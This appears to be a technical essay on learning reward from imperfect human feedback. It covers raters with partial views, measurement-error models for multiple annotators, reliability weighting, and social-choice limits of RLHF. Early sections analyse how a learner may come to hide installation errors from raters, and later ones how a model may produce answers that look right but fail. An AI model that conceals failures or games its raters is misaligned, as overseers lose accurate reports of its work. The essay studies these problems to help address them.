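A learner that knows the rater's beliefs can avoid mistakenly scoring every clean log at 0.8, but it still has to choose a row from the first table. If the truth is $x=2$ and $y=-10$ and it chooses $x=0$ and $y=8$, it will seek out hidden failures and lose 12 each time compared with success. The loss grows without limit further along the same line of solutions. Lang and colleagues prove that with one visible option and two that look alike, for either look-alike there is always an objective that fits the feedback and ranks it highest, even if it is truly the worst of the three.

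A learner that models the rater's uncertainty correctly can even do worse than ordinary RLHF. Suppose the person's true value is 0.8 for every clean log and 1 for a log with a test report that proves success. Ordinary RLHF scores both kinds of log correctly and chooses the one with the test report. The learner that models uncertainty might pick $x=0$ and $y=8$ from the identified set and choose a hidden failure.

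Lang and colleagues tested the two approaches with simulated raters in four settings, including the two above. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four. A learner with the correct belief matrix found the best policy in three, but hid errors in the fourth, the case with 50% suspicion. They attribute this failure to ambiguity. Successful installations produce the same log with and without error suppression, so the learner can infer only their average value from comparisons. One of the three successes had the same ambiguity, and they attribute that success to luck.

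### Supplying the missing equation

The clean-log example has two unknowns and one equation. A second rater can supply another, if both raters want the same thing but hold different beliefs that the learner knows. Suppose the second rater thinks a clean log means success only half the time. If the true values are $x=8/9$ and $y=0$, this rater values a clean log at 0.44, and only one pair of values satisfies both

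$$0.9x+0.1y=0.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.5x+0.5y=0.44$$

Here, 0.44 stands for 4/9. Neither rater is ever sure what happened, but their disagreement shows how much they care about the difference between success and hidden failure.

One rater can supply both equations if they find some clean logs more convincing than others. For example, the rater might be 90% confident that an installation succeeded if it took ten minutes, but only 50% confident if it took ten seconds. Lang and colleagues give an example of this type, in which two hidden states look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. The method requires that the rater care about duration only as a clue. A rater who also dislikes waiting would have another reason to value the two logs differently.

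Noise in the observations can help in the same way. In another of their examples, two outcomes have rewards of −1 and 2, and the rater sees a signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The average reward is 0 after one signal and 1 after the other. A learner that knows the signal's accuracy can triple this gap of 1 to recover the true gap of 3, even without knowing which signal the rater saw each time. But noise doesn't help in this way if a third outcome produces every signal exactly as often as an even mixture of the first two, because the rater's comparisons then don't determine the three rewards. Someone who could observe the same outcome repeatedly could still tell which of the three it was.

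An assumption about the reward can also replace the missing equation. If we assume hidden and visible failures are equally bad, then $y=0$ and $x$ must be 8/9. That assumption is plausible for someone who only wants a working program, but it is badly wrong for the person on the third line of the table, and we couldn't detect the mistake from the comparisons.

Another of Lang and colleagues' examples needs only a weaker assumption. An assistant installs Python, worth 1, and may then install NumPy, a numerical library worth a further 5. By default, the log reports only errors, so a short log means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the assistant never tried. If the rater gives a quiet success a probability of 0.9, the rater values the short log at $0.1\times1+0.9\times6=5.5$. The learner gets the value of doing nothing, and the value Python adds before a visible failure, from other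 logs. Because the return is a sum of rewards for separate states, the learner can infer that stopping after Python is worth 1 and then calculate that the quiet success is worth 6. The CUDA example has the same additive structure, but it remains ambiguous.

The most direct remedy is to let raters see more. If a rater sometimes gets the full record and compares a hidden failure with a visible one, the learner observes $y$ directly and can calculate $x$ from the old comparisons. Lang and colleagues suggest combining laborious full inspections with easier partial ones. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what happened, but this requires a way to extract the relevant information from the system and translate it into terms the rater understands.

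### When the learner has the belief wrong

All of these calculations assumed that the rater's beliefs are known. If the learner has no idea how likely the rater thinks success is, then even with $y=0$ it knows only that this probability times $x$ equals 0.8, so success could be worth 0.8 or anything more.

A wrong number is less of a problem if the equations are sufficiently different. In each line below, the truth is $x=8/9$ and $y=0$, and the learner is right that the first rater's belief is 0.9:

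| Second rater's belief, as the learner assumes it | Second rater's actual belief | Inferred value of success | Inferred value of hidden failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 1.60 |

An error of 0.05 in a rater's assumed belief does little harm when the two raters' beliefs are far apart. When the learner assumes beliefs of 0.9 and 0.85, the same error leads it to infer that people don't mind hidden failures at all. The raters value the clean log equally because they hold the same belief, but the learner attributes this to indifference between the outcomes. With an error of 0.1, it infers that people prefer hidden failure to success.

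This fits with a theorem of Lang and colleagues. If the correct belief matrix leaves no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in it cause at most proportional errors in the inferred returns, and hence in the estimated value of every policy. But how small the errors must be and the constant of proportionality both depend on the matrix. The closer two rows come to carrying the same information, the weaker the guarantee. The theorem also assumes that the rater's Boltzmann-style choice rule is correct, so it doesn't cover the other errors in rater models discussed above.

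### Beliefs about features

Nobody reading a log with thousands of lines assigns a probability to every sequence of events that might have produced it. Lang and Forré therefore suppose that people think in terms of features, such as whether the program works or whether the assistant hid an error. Each outcome $\xi$ has true feature strengths $\lambda(\xi)$, and on seeing an observation the rater believes in strengths $\epsilon(o)$. The same weights $R$ turn both into values:

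$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda(\xi)_\omega R_\omega\qquad\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon(o)_\omega R_\omega$$

Here $\omega$ runs over the features. This also covers raters who see everything but don't understand it, such as a reader who can see every line of a proof but can still be wrong about whether it is correct.

The learner can't detect a change in the weights that leaves the value of every observation the same. Such a change matters only if it alters the value of some possible outcome. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no undetectable change does this. A model is complete if the true features of every outcome are a linear combination, possibly with negative coefficients, of the features people believe in after various observations. For the two raters with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5, certain success equals 1.25 times the first belief minus 0.25 times the second, so its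 value is $1.25\times0.8-0.25\times0.44=0.89$.

The learner may also know something about which weights are possible, for instance that people don't care whether an outcome or its mirror image occurs. Such knowledge leaves fewer changes to rule out, so a model can be complete even when the raters' beliefs are less varied.

The learner has to know the true features of each outcome as well as the features the rater believes it has. To correct for a rater's misjudgment of a difficult proof, for example, it must know whether the proof is right. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial belief model always exists, with "goodness" as its only feature, but knowing how much goodness each outcome contains would mean already knowing the objective. Their approach is therefore useful only when the features are easier to determine than the objective. That seems plausible when the feature is whether a program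 runs, but less so when it is whether a research plan is wise.

Lang and Forré also relax the requirement to know the rater's features exactly. A learner can use different features if they can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the rater's own features allow. They say that such a model covers the true one, and prove that a complete covering model recovers the objective just as well. For example, the learner could use the internal representations of a large AI model, provided that some linear map translates them into the rater's concepts in a way that matches the rater's beliefs. Lang and Forré call this proposal preliminary. A richer set of features is more likely to cover the rater's, but it adds unknowns and so makes completeness harder to achieve.

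Even a rater with a full record of an interaction may mispredict its later consequences. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from the one Lang and colleagues study, since a user who acts on bad advice may discover the harm only afterwards. Raters' beliefs about the system also matter. In an experiment in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

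### When the learner cannot see everything either

In the clean-log example, the learner had information on whether each installation had worked. Often such information is missing, particularly when the relevant facts are about the user, such as their goal. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer hidden states from a history of noisy observations, using a model of the environment that it has estimated from data. It then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to people's comparisons.

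They show that the error in the learned reward is at most the sum of three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and shrinks as people provide more. The second comes from the learner's wrong beliefs about the hidden states, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third is a bias from regularisation, an adjustment that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons give little information about some features.

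The learner updates its beliefs at every step using the same imperfect model, so errors could build up over time. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if

$$\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1$$

where $\kappa_P$ measures how much the possible next states overlap when the process starts from different states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ how much the observations from different states overlap. Both lie between 0 and 1. With $\kappa_P=0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.5$, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and the bound on the average belief error never exceeds twice its value after one step.

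The condition requires the effect of past states to fade fairly quickly. If a failed installation stays failed and a successful one keeps working, their next states don't overlap. Then $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is at least 1, whatever the observations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a learner might still track such a state well, but the theorem gives no guarantee for hidden facts that persist.

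## Can several error-prone raters reveal what no single rater does?

In the clean-log example, two raters together revealed what neither could alone, but only because the learner knew what each of them believed. Usually nobody knows how good a particular rater is. But statisticians who work on measurement error have found that if several people judge the same items and their mistakes are unrelated, we can estimate how accurate they are from how often they agree.

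"Unrelated" here means conditional independence: once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error says nothing about another's.

### Two scores for each answer

Let $X$ be the true quality of an answer, and suppose two raters score it:

$$Y_1=X+U_1,\qquad Y_2=X+U_2$$

Statisticians call the errors $U_1$ and $U_2$ classical if they average zero and have nothing to do with the true quality.

Even classical error distorts conclusions. Suppose each extra point of true quality raises the share of users who return by 10 percentage points, and that true quality and the first rater's error each have a variance of 1 across answers. Half the variation in this rater's scores is then error, so an answer that scores one point above average is typically only half a point better than average. Developers who relate return rates to the scores will therefore find an effect of only 5 percentage points per point,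 however much data they collect.

A second rater solves this problem. Since the raters' errors are independent, their scores share only what comes from $X$, so the covariance of the scores is the variance of true quality, which is 1. Each rater's scores have a variance of 2, so developers can infer that half of it is error and double the estimated effect. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample, and that knowing how the errors are distributed doesn't reveal the true value for any individual case. If an answer's two scores average 2 points above the mean, the best guess is that its quality is 1.33 points above the mean.

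Two scores identify much more than a variance. A result published by the mathematician Ignacy Kotlarski in 1967 recovers the whole distribution of true quality, without assuming a particular shape for it or for the errors. Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2018), in *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity*, state the usual conditions. $X$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are continuous, have finite means and are independent of one another, and $U_1$ averages zero. Write $\phi_X(t)=\mathbb{E}[e^{itX}]$ for the characteristic function of $X$, which determines its distribution. If $\mathbb{E}[e^{itY_2}]$ is never zero, then

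$$\phi_X(t)=\exp\left(\int_0^t \frac{i\,\mathbb{E}[Y_1e^{i\tau Y_2}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{i\tau Y_2}]}\,d\tau\right)$$

The formula works because the second rater's error multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, $\phi_{U_2}(\tau)$, which cancels, and the first rater's error averages zero. This leaves the derivative of $\log\phi_X$ inside the integral.

The condition that $\mathbb{E}[e^{itY_2}]$ is never zero fails for some familiar distributions, such as the uniform distribution on an interval. *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025) describes a weaker condition, due to Evdokimov and White, that allows many such cases. A bigger difficulty is that random error blurs the scores, so quite different distributions of quality can produce nearly the same data. Kato and colleagues show how to calculate how much uncertainty this leaves.

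### What both raters get wrong

Assuming that the first rater's error averages zero is a convention. If both raters score every answer one point too high, their scores look the same as if every answer were one point better. That is why Luo (2026), in *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics*, describes the distributions as identified only "up to location". If one rater's average is higher than the other's, we can measure the difference but can't tell who is right.

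A shared constant is usually harmless, as before, but other shared errors stay hidden for the same reason. If both raters give the same bonus for length, the $X$ recovered by Kotlarski's formula is quality plus the length bonus. Adding more raters with the same bonus would not change this.

Errors can also become dependent when a dataset keeps only the two highest of several people's scores for each answer, because the second-highest score can't exceed the highest. Luo shows that recovery is still possible if the raters' errors, before this selection, are independent draws from the same distribution with suitable tails. The argument uses the answers on which the two recorded scores differ most. If no error can exceed 1 in either direction and the two scores are 2 apart, the higher score must be 1 too high and the lower one 1 too low, so the true value is halfway between them. The gap depends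 only on the errors, so these answers have the same distribution of true quality as all answers. Luo extends this to errors of unlimited size, as long as very large ones are rarer than under any normal distribution.

### Yes-or-no labels

Many raters give labels instead of scores. Suppose an answer either works (+1) or doesn't (−1). A labelling error can't be classical, because the possible mistakes depend on the truth. If the answer works, the only possible mistake is to label it −1, which is an error of −2. Scores from 1 to 5 have a similar problem, since nobody can overrate an answer that deserves a 5.

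*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) studies labels of this kind in patient records, where the true response may be unavailable. In its model, each observer has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each recorded response for each true one. The model assumes that observers err independently given the truth. To estimate the tables, the method starts with a guess at the truth, such as the majority label, and calculates the error rates that guess implies. It then uses those rates to improve the estimate of the truth, and repeats the two steps.

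Dawid and Skene call this procedure "slow but sure". But Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) point out in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that although each round improves the fit, the procedure often ends at a solution that is better only than nearby ones, so the result depends on the starting guess.

The calculation in *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) can recover error rates from the labels of only three raters. For a simple case, suppose the raters are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and each is equally accurate on answers that work and answers that don't. Let $v_i$ be rater $i$'s label, $T$ the true label and $a_i$ the average of $v_iT$, which equals the share of labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. The three values of $a_i$ are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

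The learner doesn't know $T$, but it can multiply two raters' labels together and average the result. Because $T^2=1$ and the errors are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}[v_iv_j]=\mathbb{E}[(v_iT)(v_jT)]=a_ia_j$$

| Raters | Share of answers on which they agree | Average product of their labels |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 74% | 0.48 |
| First and third | 66% | 0.32 |
| Second and third | 62% | 0.24 |

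There are three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying the first two averages and dividing by the third leaves only the first rater's accuracy:

$$a_1^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

So $a_1=0.8$, and the first rater is right $(1+0.8)/2=90\%$ of the time. The same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. Two raters would not be enough, since an average product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 90% and 80%, or of 98% and 75%.

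But 0.64 also has a negative square root. If the three raters were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and every true label were reversed, their labels would look the same. The two reversals cancel, like Armstrong and Mindermann's two minus signs. To rule this out, we need to assume that raters beat chance. Knowing this about one of them is enough, because the products then determine whether the others do too. Parisi and colleagues suggest assuming that most raters do.

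Even when the accuracies are known, some answers remain uncertain. Suppose half of all answers work. If all three raters say that an answer works, there is a 98.8% chance that it does. If the first says it works and the other two say it doesn't, there is a 50.9% chance that it doesn't. Adding many more independent raters would settle nearly every case.

### Three views in general

Real raters may recognise good answers more easily than bad ones, and there may be more than two possible truths. Joseph Kruskal proved a theorem in the 1970s that covers such cases. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) shows how widely it applies.

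Suppose there are $r$ possible truths. Write each rater's error rates as a matrix with one row for each truth, containing the probabilities of the labels. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number $I$ such that every set of $I$ rows is linearly independent. If three raters err independently given the truth, every possible truth sometimes occurs and

$$I_1+I_2+I_3\ge 2r+2$$

then unlimited labels identify all the error rates and how common each truth is. Only the names of the truths remain undetermined, which is a general version of the problem with the sign.

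With two possible truths, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A rater has rank 2 if their labels depend at all on the truth, so three such raters are enough. A rater who flips a coin has rank 1, because the two rows are identical.

With three possible truths, "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", the ranks must add up to at least 8. Suppose the third rater never reports a tie and flips a coin between A and B when the truth is a tie. This rater's row for ties is then the average of their rows for the other two truths, which limits the rank to 2. If the first two raters have rank 3, the total is 8, so the condition holds.

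Having more equations than unknowns does not guarantee that the unknowns can be recovered. Allman and colleagues describe an example from Leo Goodman with three possible truths and four yes-or-no raters. The ratings give 15 independent frequencies of rating patterns for 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many solutions fit. Five such raters are enough, except for special combinations of error rates that would arise only by coincidence. The theorem also assumes that the number of possible truths is known.

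For continuous scores, *Instrumental Variable Treatment of Nonclassical Measurement Error Models* (Hu and Schennach, 2008) lets the error depend on the true value. Hu (2025) explains in *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* that this theorem extends Kruskal's to continuous variables if the measurements are injective, meaning that different distributions of true quality always produce different distributions of scores. Hu and Schennach also assume that some measure of the error's centre, such as its mean, median or mode, is zero at every true value. For example, raters could be erratic about bad answers and cautious about excellent ones, as long as the most common score for each level of quality is the right one. This assumption ties the scores to the true scale, much as the assumption that raters beat chance does for labels.

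Hu's own results cover several hidden qualities at once. Scores from three raters, each judging four aspects of an answer, can reveal how five hidden qualities affect those scores. A rater's errors may be correlated across aspects, as when a good first impression raises all four scores. But different raters' errors must be unrelated, and each quality must have a lopsided distribution.

### A shared impression

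Now suppose that the three raters judge whether an answer *looks* as if it works, and that this impression matches the truth 75% of the time. Their labels match the impression 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent errors. They agree exactly as often as before, so the learner infers the same accuracies. But the first rater is now right about the truth only when the rater and the impression are both right or both wrong:

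$$0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.70$$

| Source of the label | Accuracy the learner infers | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 90% | 70% |
| Second rater | 80% | 65% |
| Third rater | 70% | 60% |
| All three, when they agree | 98.8% | 74% |

If half of all answers work, every combination of labels is exactly as common as it would be with three independent raters, so no test that uses only the labels can detect the difference. Adding raters who rely on the same impression would make the learner more certain of that impression, but their combined verdict could never be right more than 75% of the time.

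Algebraic checks can detect other kinds of dependence. If the average product for the second and third raters had been 0.1 instead of 0.24, the formula would have given $a_1^2=1.54$, which is impossible. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses such checks to find classifiers that are not independent. It also concludes that these tests can confirm independence without known answers. However, the three raters who share an impression would pass them all.

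The learner can also notice when only some raters share an impression. Parisi and colleagues study cartels, groups of raters who follow their own target instead of the truth. Suppose two of four raters track the truth and two track the impression, and each matches their own target 90% of the time. Raters in the same group then agree 82% of the time, while raters in different groups agree 66% of the time. Four independent raters tracking the same thing could not produce this pattern. But when half the answers work and half don't, the pattern would be the same if the groups swapped roles. Parisi and colleagues show that their weighted vote can resist a small enough cartel.

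Dependence can do less harm than this. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two common causes of dependence between medical tests: several may measure the same biomarker, or all may depend on how severe the disease is. Similarly, some answers may be harder for all raters to judge. If three raters are each right 95% of the time on the easier half of the answers and 65% on the harder half, their overall accuracy is 80%. The formula gives 84%, a much smaller error than the one caused by the shared impression.

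The model can include the dependence between raters, but the data soon provide too little information to estimate it. Three yes-or-no raters supply seven independent frequencies, and the basic model already has seven unknowns: two error rates for each rater and the share of answers that work. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, find that adding terms for dependence between diagnostic tests can leave too little information for a unique estimate.

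### A sample with known answers

To find out how well the shared impression matches the truth, developers need to know the truth for some items. Suppose they create a validation sample by running the code in 100 randomly chosen answers. The first rater will be right on about 70 of them, give or take 9, which is clearly below the inferred 90%.

They can then correct other estimates, for example with Barron's 1977 matrix method, which *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* describes. Suppose the first rater, who is 70% accurate, says that 58% of a large set of answers work. If $p$ is the true share, then $0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.58$, so 70% of them work. The inferred accuracy of 90% would have given 60%, which is the share of answers that *look* as if they work.

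But a validation sample can't supply information the raters never had. Developers now know to trust the raters much less when all three agree that an answer works, but they still don't know which of these answers fail.

Nutrition researchers face the same problem when they ask people what they eat. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that repeating the same measurement lets researchers correct for random error, but that correcting for systematic error requires using a reference instrument on part of the sample. Someone who always forgets snacks will leave them out each time they fill in the questionnaire. The reference instrument may also be imperfect.

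Corrections from a validation sample carry over to new items only if raters make the same kinds of errors on them. Suppose the impression matches the truth 75% of the time for short programs but only 55% for long ones. The first rater's accuracy then falls from 70% on short programs to 54% on long ones. The raters may still agree just as often, so developers couldn't detect the drop from the labels alone. This could well happen, because developers are likely to validate the items that are easiest to check, which may also be the easiest to judge. Training can cause the same problem later. A language model that learns from the labels may produce more answers that look right but aren't, and accuracy estimates from the old validation sample would then be too high.

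Even if the error rates carry over, the chance that an approved answer works may change. Suppose a rater judges both working and failing answers correctly 70% of the time. If half of all answers work, 70% of the answers the rater approves will work. If only a tenth of all answers work, that figure falls to about 21%. Developers should therefore transfer the error rates and recalculate how far to trust each label.

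Many preference comparisons have no known answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careful annotator's label as a random draw from the preferences of the whole population, and a careless annotator's label as a coin flip. This makes it hard to check annotators against an expert. If 60% of people prefer A, a perfectly careful annotator agrees with a perfectly careful expert only 52% of the time, while a coin-flipper agrees with the expert 50% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons.

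An alternative proposal is to check whether annotators make the same choices when shown the same comparisons again. This can be far more efficient if careful annotators nearly always repeat their choices, because someone choosing at random between two answers repeats only about half of them. But self-consistency measures only care, so the check would miss the bias of an annotator who always chooses the longer answer and is therefore perfectly consistent.

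### Weighting annotators by reliability

People who build RLHF datasets often combine several annotators' labels by simple majority. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that the standard pipeline implicitly assumes that combining conflicting labels recovers the true signal. Newer methods estimate how reliable each annotator is but still assume there is a true preference to recover.

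*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies Dawid and Skene's model to comparisons with three possible labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. An annotator's reliability score is their estimated probability of giving the right label, averaged over the three possible true labels. The method discards comparisons whose most probable true label is a tie, and gives the rest more weight in training when reliable annotators agree on them.

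They tested the method on two datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 that they used has 11,824 comparisons from 6 annotators. They trained models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and with two related methods, SimPO and IPO. For one of the two language models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of answers that beat those of an older GPT-4 model, adjusted for length, was:

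| Training method | MultiPref, standard | MultiPref, reliability-weighted | HelpSteer2, standard | HelpSteer2, reliability-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 40.3% |
| IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 38.7% | 38.8% |

The model's win rate was 30.3% before this training, so standard DPO and SimPO on HelpSteer2 lowered it slightly, while the weighted versions raised it.

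Across both language models and all three benchmark measures, 32 of 36 scores rose and 4 fell. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, and ten of those came from SimPO, which did very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting. So the method seems to help most when the training procedure is sensitive to noisy labels.

Some of the gain may come from discarding difficult comparisons. The share classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. To test this explanation, Huang and colleagues trained another DPO model on MultiPref after removing the comparisons that annotators said they were least confident about. Its win rate was 36.1%, against 38.3% for the full method. When they kept the weights but used simple majority labels, the win rate was 35.8%, so most of the benefit came from estimating the labels better.

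The reliability estimates are less certain. On MultiPref, most of the annotators with very low scores had labelled only a few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of annotations as if it were one person, which they acknowledge may add noise.

Higher benchmark scores are also not direct evidence that the method recovered people's true preferences. Automatic evaluators score these benchmarks, and if they favor the same style as the annotators, a model that learns that style will score higher.

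Reliability weighting can even favour the wrong annotators. Suppose the three raters who share an impression are joined by a fourth who always judges correctly whether an answer works. The fourth rater's labels match the impression 75% of the time, so the learner infers an accuracy of 75%. It then gives this rater less weight than the first two, whose real accuracies are 70% and 65%. Weighting by agreement can also penalise a careful annotator for wanting something different from the rest.

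## What does pooled feedback identify when raters want different things?

Treating disagreement as error is reasonable when the question is whether a program runs. But when people compare two jokes, each may be reporting their own taste correctly. In that case there is no single true objective to recover, and developers have to decide how to combine the individual ones. The usual target is average utility, the mean of how much each person values an answer.

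### One win rate, several populations

Suppose 60% of raters value answer A 2 units more than answer B, and the other 40% value B 4 units more than A. All of them follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the majority chooses A 88.1% of the time and the minority 1.8% of the time. The pooled win rate for A is

$$0.6\times0.881+0.4\times0.018\approx0.536$$

A reward model fitted to this rate puts A ahead by 0.14. But average utility favours B by $0.4\times4-0.6\times2=0.4$. At least two other populations would produce the same rate:

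| Population | Average utility of A minus B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% prefer A by 2, 40% prefer B by 4 | −0.4 | 54% |
| Everyone prefers A by 0.14 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Everyone prefers A by 2, but about nine labels in ten are coin flips | 2 | 54% |

The raters disagree about values in the first population, are nearly indifferent in the second and are careless in the third. If each rater labels the pair only once, adding more raters won't help distinguish these populations.

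The trouble arises because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A gap of 2 moves someone's choice rate 38 percentage points away from 50%, while a gap of 4 moves it only 48 points. If the minority preferred B by 40 instead of 4, A's pooled win rate would fall only from 53.6% to 52.8%, although B's average advantage would grow from 0.4 to 14.8. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that pooled win rates reliably identify the answer with the highest average utility only if the curve is a straight line. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that with two raters and two answers, any method's estimate of the average reward can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount, even with unlimited comparisons.

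### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, momentary mistakes, facts that only the rater can see, and the criterion the rater was applying. The term therefore covers both error and disagreement.

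They prove that standard reward learning, given unlimited data and free to assign any score to any answer, ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century Frenchman, Jean-Charles de Borda, and an answer's Borda count is its average win rate against the other answers. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, nudging the reward of answer $y$ up or down brings no improvement, which for the Bradley–Terry model means that the predicted average win rate equals the observed one:

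$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry curve, $r$ is the learned reward, and $z$ is a random answer from those used in the comparisons. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher learned reward.

The ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers are in the dataset. If we add an answer C that the majority values 5 units less than B and the minority values exactly as much as A, B beats C 99% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time. B's average win rate is then 73% and A's is 67%, so the reward model ranks B first, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

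Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The information matters a great deal to a minority. Including it gives higher average utility, but leaving it out gets a higher Borda count.

The two rules sometimes agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, apart from some unusual distributions. Disagreement then acts like ordinary noise. This condition fails in the Pell Grant example because the disagreement is concentrated on one kind of answer.

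They also propose a reward model that outputs a distribution of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without giving the model these labels. In one version of the model, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in utility after training on the helpfulness half, 77% after training on the harmlessness half and 53% after training on both. The drop shows that the method can detect hidden context but can't distinguish error from disagreement, because both widen the same distribution.

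The distributions were still useful. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. When another version of the model scored each answer by the low end of its distribution, this rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

### How much average utility can be lost?

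Even if developers can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, they might find one that is nearly as good. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how close a method gets. A method's distortion is the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. The paper assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where $\beta$ measures how consistent a user's choices are and is the same for everyone.

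If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

however many users there are. When nothing holds the policy close to the original language model, RLHF selects the answer with the highest Borda count, and its distortion is at most the square of this number:

| $\beta$ | How often someone with the strongest possible preference chooses their favourite | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
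|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The proof of the lower bound uses a population in which every win rate is exactly 50%. With $\beta=5$, 4.8% of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and all others 0. The remaining 95.2% give the special answer 0 and all others 0.02. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel in the win rates, but the special answer has an average utility of 0.048 and the others 0.019, a ratio of about 2.5. Since either answer is equally likely to win every comparison, a learner can only guess which answer is special, and with many answers it will almost always guess wrong.

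These ratios depend on where zero is set. If every user also got 1 unit from receiving any answer, their choices and the absolute loss would not change, but the ratio would be 1.03. A distortion of 2.5 therefore means a large loss only if the worst answers are worth about zero.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the lower bound exactly. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. Gölz and colleagues bound the curved win rate by a straight line:

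$$P(x\text{ preferred to }y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;\beta\left(\tfrac14\,\bar u(x)-\ell\,\bar u(y)\right),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}{\beta}$$

where $\bar u$ is average utility. Let $x$ come from the NLHF policy and $y$ from the policy with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least 0 on average, so the best policy's utility is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times NLHF's, and $1/(4\ell)$ equals the lower bound. This is a guarantee about the worst case and doesn't mean that NLHF identifies the best answer. With only A and B to choose from, it would pick A, because A wins 54% of the time.

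Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ under the usual limit on how far training can move the policy from the original model. Suppose $\beta=10$ and nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that almost everyone loves. Most users value A at 0.1 and B at 0, but 3 in 10,000 want only B. B then beats C in about 3.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and A beats C in about 2.7, so B gets the higher reward, even though users value A over 300 times as much on average. If the original model almost never produces C, the limit prevents training from moving the policy far toward C, so training favors B over A.

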